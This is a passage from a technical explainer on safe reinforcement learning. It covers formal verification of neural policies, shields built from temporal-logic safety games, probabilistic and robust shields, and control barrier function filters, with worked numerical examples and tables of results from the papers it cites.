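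2. Train the network with boxes as inputs, so that it chooses the same action for every state in a box.
3. Use the known dynamics to work out which boxes can follow which. The result is a finite model, and a model checker tests it against the specification.
4. If the check fails, split the boxes in the counterexample into smaller ones and return to step 2. If it succeeds, stop.

Since the network acts the same way in every state in a box, the finite model covers everything it can do. The model checker can therefore check that something eventually happens, as well as that something never happens. Smaller boxes allow finer control but make the model larger. For example, suppose the network does not push when the machine is in the box from −0.5 to 0.5. The machine's distance from the target then grows by a fifth at each step until it leaves the box, so it can never settle at the target.

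Jin and colleagues call the resulting systems correct by construction because the procedure outputs only policies that pass verification. On six standard control tasks, these policies earned rewards comparable to or higher than those of conventionally trained policies. The guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics and holds only if the policy still receives boxes instead of exact states after training.

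Set-based training is less strict. At each update, the algorithm passes a set of nearby states through the network, instead of one state at a time, and adjusts the weights according to the set of outputs. This does not prove anything by itself, but it produces networks whose outputs spread less, so the reachable sets grow more slowly.

ARCH-COMP measures the effect of training on verification with two controllers for a robot that has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only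 the set-trained controller.

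## Shields that block unsafe actions

When a policy fails verification, the engineer knows it is unsafe but still has no safe policy. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to steer through a simple simulated world and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 test runs, but for each one, a verifier found inputs for which it could hit a wall. They analysed hundreds of trained policies in all and found none that was safe for every input.

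A shield blocks a network's unsafe actions without changing the network. A program computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a model of the environment. Because this computation doesn't use the network, the safety guarantee covers any policy, even one that is still learning or acts at random.

### From a rule to a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

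The engineer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, where G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". The formula G(level < 100) means that the tank never overflows. The wear rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

It means that whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. A program then turns the rules into a shield:

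1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads what happens at each step. For the valve, its state records how recently the valve moved. It enters an error state as soon as a run breaks a rule.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, called the abstraction, which includes everything that could happen and perhaps more. It needs only the details that matter for the rules. For the tank, these are the water level and the limits on the flow, but not the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn about.
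3. Combine the two automata into a game between the system and its environment. At each turn, the environment produces any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the rule automaton reaches its error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. Solve the game. Start with all states that do not break a rule, and remove every state from which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set. Repeat this until nothing changes.

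The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set within the rules. The shield permits any action that is certain to lead to another state in this set. For the tank, the shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

For the two-neuron machine, the rule is G(|x| ≤ 8). The first round removes all distances above 7.5 and the second those above 7.08. Each round shrinks the gap between the bound and 5 by a sixth. The backward analysis in the previous section gave the same bounds for the two-neuron policy, but here they hold for every policy, because each round considers all available actions. The seventh round removes the distance 6, which is well within the limit of 8, because a machine that starts there crashes at step 7 even if it pushes with full strength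 throughout.

If the game has finitely many states, the procedure eventually stops, because each round before the last removes at least one state. If the distance is continuous, the bound approaches 5 but never reaches it, and stopping early does not give a safe set. For example, the bound after seven rounds is 5.84, but no action keeps a machine at 5.84 within that bound. An engineer can make the game finite by dividing the distances into boxes. With boxes 0.8 wide, the procedure stops after four rounds with a bound of 4.8. The resulting shield is sound but slightly too cautious, because it rules out distances between 4.8 and 5, from which the machine could still be kept safe.

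With the exact bound of 5, the shield permits an action u if 1.2x + u is between −5 and 5:

| Distance x | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 3 | All, from −1 to 1 |
| 4 | −1 to 0.2 |
| 4.5 | −1 to −0.4 |
| 5 | Only −1 |
| 6 | None |

The two-neuron network chooses a permitted action at every distance up to 5, so the shield never interferes with it.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that was already trained without one. The agent can rank several actions, and the shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one.

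The proof that a shielded agent never breaks the rules is by induction. It assumes that the run starts in the control-invariant set and that the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. No state in the set breaks a rule, and every state in it has at least one permitted action. Every permitted action leads to another state in the set, so the agent never leaves it. This is true however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training.

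Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than its abstraction of the environment requires. It blocks an action only if, in the abstraction, the environment could then behave in a way that makes the agent break a rule whatever it does later. A crude abstraction can make the shield needlessly strict, because it may allow behavior that a more accurate one would rule out.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" tests shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the submarine game Seaquest. Synthesis took at most two seconds where the paper reports a time. The car's shield was simple because the only information it needed was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. Without the shield, the deep network driving the car was still crashing at the end of training. With the shield, it never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced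 two rules about when to surface and left the agent's performance unchanged. On the water tank, all agents found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much faster.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalize the blocked action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that it will stop. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shielding on a two-player version of Snake. The shield improved performance during training in every case, but it has to stay in place afterwards. In most experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when blocked actions received penalties.

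### When reality departs from the model

The most common objection to shields is that they need a model, while reinforcement learning is attractive largely because it does not need one. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the requirement is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the state, somebody has to supply information about which actions are safe in which states. That still leaves the question of what happens when the information is wrong.

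Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address this with a technique they call Justified Speculative Control. The engineer describes the system as a mixture of discrete decisions and differential equations, for example a car that can either accelerate or coast. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X then helps to prove that a controller for this model is safe. The controller usually leaves several actions open, so that the agent can learn which of them works best. From the proof, a tool called ModelPlex derives two formulas that the system evaluates as it runs:

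- The controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could have chosen the proposed action.
- The model monitor checks whether the last observed change of state is possible in the model.

As long as the model monitor detects no discrepancy between the observations and the model, the agent may choose only verified actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the safety proof then carries over to the learning agent and to the finished policy. Once the observations contradict the model, the agent may take any action, because a proof about the wrong model does not justify restricting it. To guide the agent, Fulton and Platzer use the monitors to compute a reward for returning to states that the model describes correctly. In preliminary experiments with a simulated cruise control, this reward reduced the number of unsafe states, but it does not guarantee safety.

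A model monitor can also detect an error too late. Suppose the two-neuron machine carries the heavier load from the section on test records, so that the distance grows by a quarter per step and the dividing line is at 4. At x = 3, the original shield permits every action. If the agent chooses u = 1, the model predicts 4.6 but the machine reaches 4.75. The monitor detects the difference after one step, but by then the machine is past 4 and a crash is unavoidable.

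### Risk per action and risk per run

In many environments, every action has some small chance of breaking the safety rule, so a classical shield would block almost every action. Probabilistic shields permit some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. The agent can therefore always act, but in those states even the permitted actions exceed the threshold.

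Even if every action meets the shield's risk threshold, the risk over a whole run can be much higher than that threshold. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a crash and is otherwise harmless, and a safe alternative is always available. The action's risk is 1%, because the agent could choose the safe alternative from then on, so a shield with a 5% threshold permits it every time. An agent that takes the action 100 times has a 63% chance of crashing (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

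A shield that calculates only a limited number of steps ahead can also miss later danger. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a threshold of 5% on a task with two roads of 100 steps each, one safe and one more rewarding but dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies took the dangerous road and 40.1% of their runs were unsafe. They took the safe road and had no unsafe runs when the lookahead was 100 steps or more.

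Ideally, an engineer would set a limit on the probability of a safety violation over the whole run, and the shield would enforce it while permitting every policy that meets it. A classical shield does this for a limit of zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do this.

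The proof uses an example like this one. A coin flip sends an agent into room A or room B. Each room has a harmless button and a dangerous one that always causes a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that presses the dangerous button in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is. A shield that permits every safe policy must therefore permit the dangerous button in both rooms, because a run through one room doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other. But the shield then also permits a policy that presses the dangerous button in both rooms and always crashes.

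A shield must make an assumption about the situations that a run did not reach. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those situations. It permits every safe policy but does not guarantee that the agent stays within the safety limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in their tests it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

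Between these extremes are safe shields that cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. For example, a shield might permit the dangerous button in room A but not in room B. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each episode, they review the choices the shield blocked and permit each one from then on if every policy the shield would then allow meets the limit. The update has to wait until the episode ends, because a shield that changed immediately would permit the dangerous button in whichever room the agent had entered, and the agent would always crash.

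The researchers compared shields on policies that had trained for reward alone. With a limit of 20% on the probability of failure, the results included the following:

| Task | No shield: failures | Classical shield: failures / choices permitted | Threshold per action: failures / choices permitted | Shield built online: failures / choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 797 states | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% |
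| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% |
| Drone delivery, 87,000 states | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% |

On two of the three tasks, the per-action threshold blocked nothing, and the failure rate stayed above the limit. On the largest task, it worked well and was more permissive than the new shield, but with no guarantee that it would. The new shield has to store the history of each run, which took up to 432 MB of additional memory in these tests. It still handled at least 700 decisions per second.

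### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations require exact transition probabilities, which an engineer usually has to estimate. Suppose an action caused a slip once in 100 trials. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. After 10 slips in 1,000 trials, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to 0.5% to 1.8%. A shield that permits a slip risk of at most 5%, and uses the upper end of the interval as the risk, blocks the action after 100 trials and permits it after 1,000.

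*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields on this principle. The method computes an interval for every transition probability and divides the permitted error among the intervals, so that with, say, 95% confidence, every interval contains the true probability. The shield then guarantees that the limit holds for the whole run, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals are correct, the guarantee also holds in the real environment, during training and afterwards.

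Their shield also avoids the problem with the two rooms, because the agent has to plan its risks in advance. The agent starts with a budget, the permitted probability of breaking the rule. With each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk. With a budget of 50%, the agent can assign 100% to room A and 0% to room B, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a permitted choice always exists and, under mild assumptions, that the shield allows every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals.

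This proof that there is always an action applies only once a shield exists. With too few samples, the intervals can be so wide that no policy meets the limit in the worst case, as happened on a slippery version of Pacman. The method also requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for those that are, because a transition absent from the samples might still occur later.

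The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields built from plain estimates often violated the limit when there were few samples. Robust shields met the limit in every case where one existed. Their rewards were low with few samples, but with more samples their results were close to those obtained with known probabilities. Each configuration ran for only 15 evaluation episodes with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a low failure rate, so the main evidence for safety is the proof.

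These samples came from a simulator. Without one, the agent has to collect samples in the real environment before it has a reliable shield. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities during training and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They found that a cautious early shield can permanently block large parts of the environment, because the agent never collects the data that would show those parts to be safe. So their agent picks a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it.

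This gives up the guarantee during training. The default method for estimating the intervals has no statistical guarantee either, although another version does. With a threshold of 5% and the default lookahead of 100 steps, the final policies were unsafe in at most 4.4% of runs on four of the five tasks and in 8.3% on the fifth, an aircraft task. On that task, the shield usually found no action that met the threshold, so it fell back on the least risky ones.

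### Large state spaces

Solving the game in advance requires computing a result for every state. Five robots that can each be in 100 places have ten billion combinations of positions. Engineers can shrink the game with a coarser abstraction, but this can make the shield block safe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by calculating risks at run time. Their online shield is meant for agents that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that can turn only at the end of a corridor. While the robot drives down the corridor, the shield accounts for all positions the other agents could reach in the meantime and computes the risk of each turn over the next k steps. It blocks turns that are much riskier than the safest one, so at least one turn is always allowed.

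However, the shield can't detect danger beyond the next k steps. On the two-neuron machine, a shield that looks three steps ahead would permit u = 1 at x = 4.5, which takes the machine to 6.4. From there, the machine can stay within the limit for the remaining two steps, but it can't avoid a later crash. Könighofer and colleagues also give no upper limit on the computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the result is late.

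A shield that checks every decision can also be slow when its rules involve continuous quantities. Corsi and colleagues tested a shield on their five best policies, which had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without it. There were no collisions with the shield, which changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but the time overhead was 31 to 40 times.

They therefore use verification to find where the shield is unnecessary. ε-ProVe, one of the sampling methods from the previous section, first divides the inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not. The verifier Marabou then checks the regions marked as safe, and the shield switches on only in regions that fail either check. This keeps the guarantee for the finished policy but does not protect the agent during training, because every change to the weights would require a new verification.

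Tempest is the only tool Pranger and Könighofer know of that builds shields for probabilistic environments. They say reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields partly because Tempest was hard to connect to the usual Python software. Their library TempestPy connects the two. It comes with a set of grid worlds whose models are generated automatically, but for any other environment the engineer still has to write the model in a specialised language.

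### Learned recovery policies

Some methods learn the safe fallback as well. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. Before executing the task policy's action, the system estimates the risk of taking it and following the recovery policy afterwards. If the risk is below the threshold for that step, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it uses the recovery policy's action.

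To keep the risk of a whole run within a limit, the thresholds for all its steps must add up to no more than that limit. For a limit of 5% over 100 steps, each threshold could be 0.05%. A failed run has a last step at which the task policy acted, and the risk of failing after that step was below its threshold. The sum of the thresholds therefore bounds the total risk, except for any risk that the recovery policy carries from the start, which the engineer must add.

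Equal thresholds are usually too strict. They would block the action with a 1% crash risk every time, although an agent could take it five times with a total risk of only 4.9%. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget, from which the system subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

How strong the guarantee is depends on how the system obtains its risk estimates:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the limit holds from the beginning of training.
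- If the system estimates the probabilities from experience, the guarantee is statistical and requires many visits to every combination of state and action. With 100 states, a lookahead of 10 steps and a permitted error of 1%, the formula gives about 100 million visits to each combination, before constants and a logarithmic factor.
- If the system learns the risks directly, without estimating the probabilities, the guarantee holds only once the learning has converged.

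All three versions also assume that any excessive risk appears within a known number of steps. The two-road task shows what can happen if this number is too small.

When the probabilities were known, RECREG achieved higher returns than ProbShield, which distributes a risk budget among the possible next states much as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. On a grid world with bombs, for example, RECREG's average return was 26.3 and ProbShield's was 19.0. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the many extra choices an agent must learn to make when distributing a budget. RECREG also had the higher return on a media-streaming task, but its measured safety probability was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96% though within measurement error.

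For environments with too many states for a table, RECREG is combined with DreamerV3, which trains an agent inside a neural model of its environment. In Seaquest, where the agent learned from screen images, the combination scored higher than every method it was compared with and kept the violation rate low. Its risk estimates come from simulated runs in the learned model, so the safety guarantee holds only if that model is accurate enough, which the experiments do not prove.

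## Barrier functions and safety filters for continuous control

Shields suit systems with a limited number of states and actions. But a motor can apply any force within a range, and dividing the forces and states into boxes soon produces too many boxes. Control engineers instead describe the safe region with a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it, and they limit how fast h may fall. If every state in the region has an allowed action that meets this limit, h is a control barrier function.

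### The barrier condition

For a system that moves in steps, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, write the condition as

h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.5, h may lose at most half its value per step. The safety proof takes one line. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

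For continuous motion, the condition limits the rate of change:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. To prove safety, multiply h by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative if the condition holds. The product therefore never falls, so h(t) is at least e^(−αt)h(0), which is zero or more.

For the two-neuron machine, h(x) = 5 − |x| is a barrier function. With γ = 0.5 and positive x, the condition is 1.2x + u ≤ 5 − 0.5(5 − x), which simplifies to u ≤ 2.5 − 0.7x. The bound 2.5 − 0.7x is at least −1 for every x up to 5, so the motor can always meet the condition.

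### The filter program

For a proposed action u, the safety filter solves for the closest action v that meets the condition:

minimise ‖v − u‖²
subject to h(next x under v) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with v within the motor's limits

At x = 4.5, h is 0.5 and must not fall below 0.25 at the next step, so the next distance can be at most 4.75. If the policy proposed no push (u = 0), the machine would reach 5.4, so the filter would change u to −0.65.

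In continuous time, the action often enters the dynamics linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)v. The constraint is then

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)v) ≥ −αh(x)

which is linear in v. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard solvers handle small ones quickly. With a single constraint a·v ≥ b and no motor limits, no solver is necessary. The filter leaves u alone if a·u ≥ b and otherwise adds (b − a·u)a/‖a‖².

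The choice of γ determines how early the filter intervenes:

| Distance x | Largest permitted action, γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 1, the filter permits the same actions as the exact shield from the previous section. Smaller values make the machine brake earlier but also rule out some safe actions.

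The guarantee does not cover progress toward the target. If the policy proposes u = 0 at every step from 4.5, the machine moves to 4.75, 4.875 and so on, always closer to 5. It never crashes, but it never returns to the target, and soon a very small error in the model would be enough to push it past 5.

### Limits on the action

The specification requires |x| ≤ 8, so an engineer might try h(x) = 8 − |x|. With γ = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ 4 − 0.7x. At x = 7 this permits u = −0.9, which moves the machine to x = 7.5. There the condition requires u ≤ −1.25, but the motor can only produce −1, so the quadratic program has no solution. Applying u = −1 anyway doesn't help, because the machine moves to 8 and then to 8.6, which is over the limit.

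The filter finds a solution at every distance up to about 7.14, although a crash is unavoidable from any distance above 5. A set can therefore look safe but have no valid barrier function, because the available actions are too weak to keep the system inside it. With an unlimited motor, 8 − |x| would have been a valid barrier function.

Delayed effects cause a similar difficulty. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) explains it with the relative degree of a constraint, which is the number of times one has to differentiate the constraint before the action appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 for a robot that controls its velocity and 2 for a robot that controls its acceleration. In the second case, the action has no immediate effect on how fast the robot approaches the limit, so the basic condition can't select a safe action. High-order barrier functions add conditions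 on the derivatives, but these require a model of the dynamics.

### Why finding h is the hard part

Using a barrier function requires solving one small optimisation problem per step, but finding the function means finding a control-invariant set. Yun and colleagues describe two standard methods, both of which scale poorly. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest such set by solving a differential equation over a grid of states, which takes 10²⁰ points for ten variables with 100 grid points each. Sum-of-squares optimisation avoids the grid by searching for a polynomial h, but it also becomes computationally demanding as variables are added, and the sets it finds are often much smaller than necessary.

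A set that is too small can make a filter nearly useless. In one of Yun and colleagues' tests, a vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A policy with a sum-of-squares barrier never left the lane, but its typical sideways error was 1.75 metres, about the same as if the vehicle had driven straight down the middle.

### Neural barrier functions

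Since h is a function, a neural network can learn it. For the machine, two hidden neurons are enough, because 5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 5 − |x|. As with the repaired certificates described earlier, training on sampled states can leave gaps, and even a small gap can remove the protection.

Suppose training produces h(x) = 5.2 − |x| instead. With γ = 0.5, the motor can meet the condition at every distance up to 5.14, or 98.9% of the range, so nearly all states in a random test would pass. But from 5.1 the filter lets the machine move to 5.15, where no allowed action meets the condition, and the machine then crashes. A learned h therefore gives no safety guarantee until a verifier has checked it.

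Some recent methods use barrier-like networks without such a proof. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained several networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid a fall over a set number of future steps. Part of the training objective resembles the barrier condition, since it discourages predictions that drop sharply along safe runs. A filter then changes the robot's actions to keep the more pessimistic predictions high. The evidence for safety comes from tests in which the filter reduced serious failures when the researchers pushed the robot, disturbed its actions or changed the terrain. Predicting further ahead helped the robot avoid delayed falls, but made the networks harder to train and sometimes overcautious.

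Zhou and colleagues learn the dynamics instead of the barrier function h. They add a margin to the barrier condition and adjust it during operation. The margin grows after a prediction error exceeds it and shrinks otherwise. This adjustment addresses the weakness that Kushwaha and Biron found in fixed margins, but the guarantee is still probabilistic.

### PS2-RL: a backup policy defines the safe set

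Yun and colleagues' own method, PS2-RL, avoids computing the invariant set in advance. It starts from a small base set around a resting point, with a simple controller that provably keeps the system inside. A backup policy steers the system to the base set from further away. The safe region consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a fixed time without breaking a limit. This region is control-invariant because the system can always follow the backup policy. The computer checks whether a state is in the region by simulating the backup policy from that state.

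For the machine, the base set could be all distances up to 2, and the backup policy a full push towards the target. This policy reaches the base set within 10 steps from distances up to 4.51, and within 20 steps from distances up to 4.92. A backup policy that pushed at half strength could never recover from distances beyond 2.5, so the choice of backup policy determines how much freedom the system has.

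Engineers usually design the backup policy by hand. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had already used reinforcement learning to train an additional backup policy. PS2-RL trains its backup policy with an objective designed for that task. A run that reaches the base set safely in N steps receives a reward of βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and any other run receives zero. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely and, where it can, quickly. The resulting network doesn't have to be verified, because if it chooses poor actions from some state, the simulated run misses the base set and the state doesn't count as safe.

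In the second phase, a separate policy learns the actual task. Its last layer solves a quadratic program at every step. The program accounts for how each possible action would shift the simulated backup run, and it limits how fast the safety margins along that run may shrink. Three properties make this workable:

- The constraints are linear in the action, because the backup run is fixed while the program solves for the action.
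- The backup policy's own action always satisfies them, so the program always has a solution, even with weak motors.
- Every motor can influence the predicted run, so the method doesn't need high-order barrier functions.

The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the network's proposed action would change the executed one. The policy therefore learns to do its task under the safety constraints. Yun and colleagues also prove that the layer doesn't limit which of the permitted policies the network can represent.

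They tested PS2-RL on the lane task and on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a vertical loop. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres and the ceiling at 3 metres, so no safe policy could follow the path exactly. For each method, they trained ten policies and ran 1,000 episodes with each:

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
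|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Heavy penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Conventional barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

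The heavy penalty also produced a perfect record on the lane task, but no proof of safety, and the same approach failed in a few quadrotor episodes. The conventional filter did poorly on the quadrotor because its high-order condition could correct only the thrust, not the rotation needed to fly a loop.

The learned backup policy accounts for much of PS2-RL's advantage. On the quadrotor, it could recover from 84% of the tested states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. Near the ceiling, the learned policy could recover from 69.3% and the hand-designed policy from 35.5%. In a separate test on the lane task, which allowed three seconds for recovery instead of one, the learned policy's safe region covered 98% of the largest possible safe set at one speed.

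PS2-RL needs little computing power while it runs. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds for the simulated quadrotor. Adding two walls as obstacles alongside the ceiling nearly tripled the number of constraints and raised the time to 0.82 milliseconds, and all 10,000 episodes remained safe. The method has not yet controlled a physical robot. Its proof requires known dynamics, a start inside the safe region, and control steps short enough that the system stays safe between them.

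### Training with the filter and removing it

An engineer can also add the filter to a policy that has already been trained. To measure the effect of training with the filter, Yun and colleagues attached the same projection layer to a quadrotor policy trained without any safety constraint. The filtered policy was safe in all 1,000 episodes, but its typical speed error was 1.12 metres per second, compared with 0.63 for the policy trained with the layer.

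They then removed the layer from the policy that had trained with it. This policy hit the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes. It had learned to rely on the layer to correct its actions.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) deliberately removes the filter after training because the policy must control a humanoid robot with noisy sensors and little time for computation at each step. During training, a barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction and with the violation of the barrier condition. This penalty pushes the policy toward actions that are safe without correction.

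They first tried this on a simple navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs that succeeded:

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | No filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

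A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, much like the Snake policies trained with a shield. The penalty prevented most of this dependence. Under normal conditions, training with both was hardly better than training with the penalty alone, but when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, training with both gave a success rate of 91.7% without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

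Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and ran them on the robot without further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms made it catch its feet and stumble. It sensed the position and movement of its joints but could not see the stairs.

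No formal safety guarantee remains once the filter is off. Yang and colleagues do prove a theorem, but it concerns a simplified model with a safe controller. For obstacles, the model is a point that moves at whatever velocity the controller chooses, and for stairs it describes the position of a foot. The theorem shows that a filter designed for continuous time still nearly works in a simulation with short time steps. After k steps of length Δt,

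h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏh(0) − μ/(αΔt)

where h(0) is the starting value and μ bounds the error from treating h as a straight line within each step. The last term vanishes as the steps become shorter. The theorem doesn't cover the full robot or a network that acts without a filter. In the navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, so the case for the humanoid's safety rests on test runs.

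### POLICEd RL: a buffer in front of the limit

In POLICEd RL, Bouvier and colleagues build the guarantee into the network, so nothing has to correct its actions at run time. They force the network to be affine (linear plus a constant) in a buffer next to the unsafe region. If the dynamics are also close to affine there, checking the buffer's corners is enough, because a linear function over a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. So if the system moves away from the limit at every corner, it does so throughout the buffer.

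Suppose the machine's buffer runs from 3.3 to 5. The distance changes by 0.2x + u per step. The two-neuron policy always uses u = −1 there, so the change rises steadily from −0.34 at 3.3 to 0 at 5 and is never positive. The buffer must also be wide enough that the machine can't cross it in one step. It is, because even a full push in the wrong direction from 3.3 takes the machine only to 4.96.

The method needs no equations for the dynamics, only a bound on how far they depart from an affine formula in the buffer, which Bouvier and colleagues estimate numerically. As with an estimated Lipschitz constant, the proof fails if the estimate is too low. The guarantee begins only after training has produced a policy that passes the check, and it covers linear constraints of relative degree 1 in environments without randomness. In simulations of a seven-joint robotic arm, the method kept to the constraint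 more reliably than the alternatives and earned more reward.

### Safe actions from reachable sets

A filter can also work without a barrier function if it has an invariant set and can compute where each action might lead. Suppose unpredictable gusts shift the machine by up to 0.1 per step. The largest set it can then be guaranteed to stay in is |x| ≤ 4.5, because 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5. At x = 4, an action u leads somewhere between 4.7 + u and 4.9 + u. This whole interval must lie within the set, so u can be at most −0.4, and a filter would change a proposed action of 0 to −0.4.

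Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, computes safe actions this way for cars, ships and drones. Verifying a finished driving policy would require listing every traffic situation that could arise, whereas an online check only has to handle the vehicle's current situation. As with a coarse shield, a model that allows for too many possible behaviours by other road users may block every action except standing still at a junction. Krasowski ran two such methods on physical hardware to show that they are fast enough for online use.

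### When many proposals become one action

A filter that changes actions also changes what the policy can learn from them. At x = 4.5, the filter with γ = 0.5 turns every proposal from −0.65 to 1 into −0.65. The machine moves to the same place and earns the same reward each time, so the policy can't learn from experience that a proposal of −0.6 was nearly right and 1 was far off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares its effects on two ways of training with a filter.

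One way to train a policy with a safety filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. When the filter turns several proposals into the same action (aliasing), a perfect critic would give them all the same estimate, so the policy would get no direction. In practice, the critic's errors often create a slope that the policy can follow.

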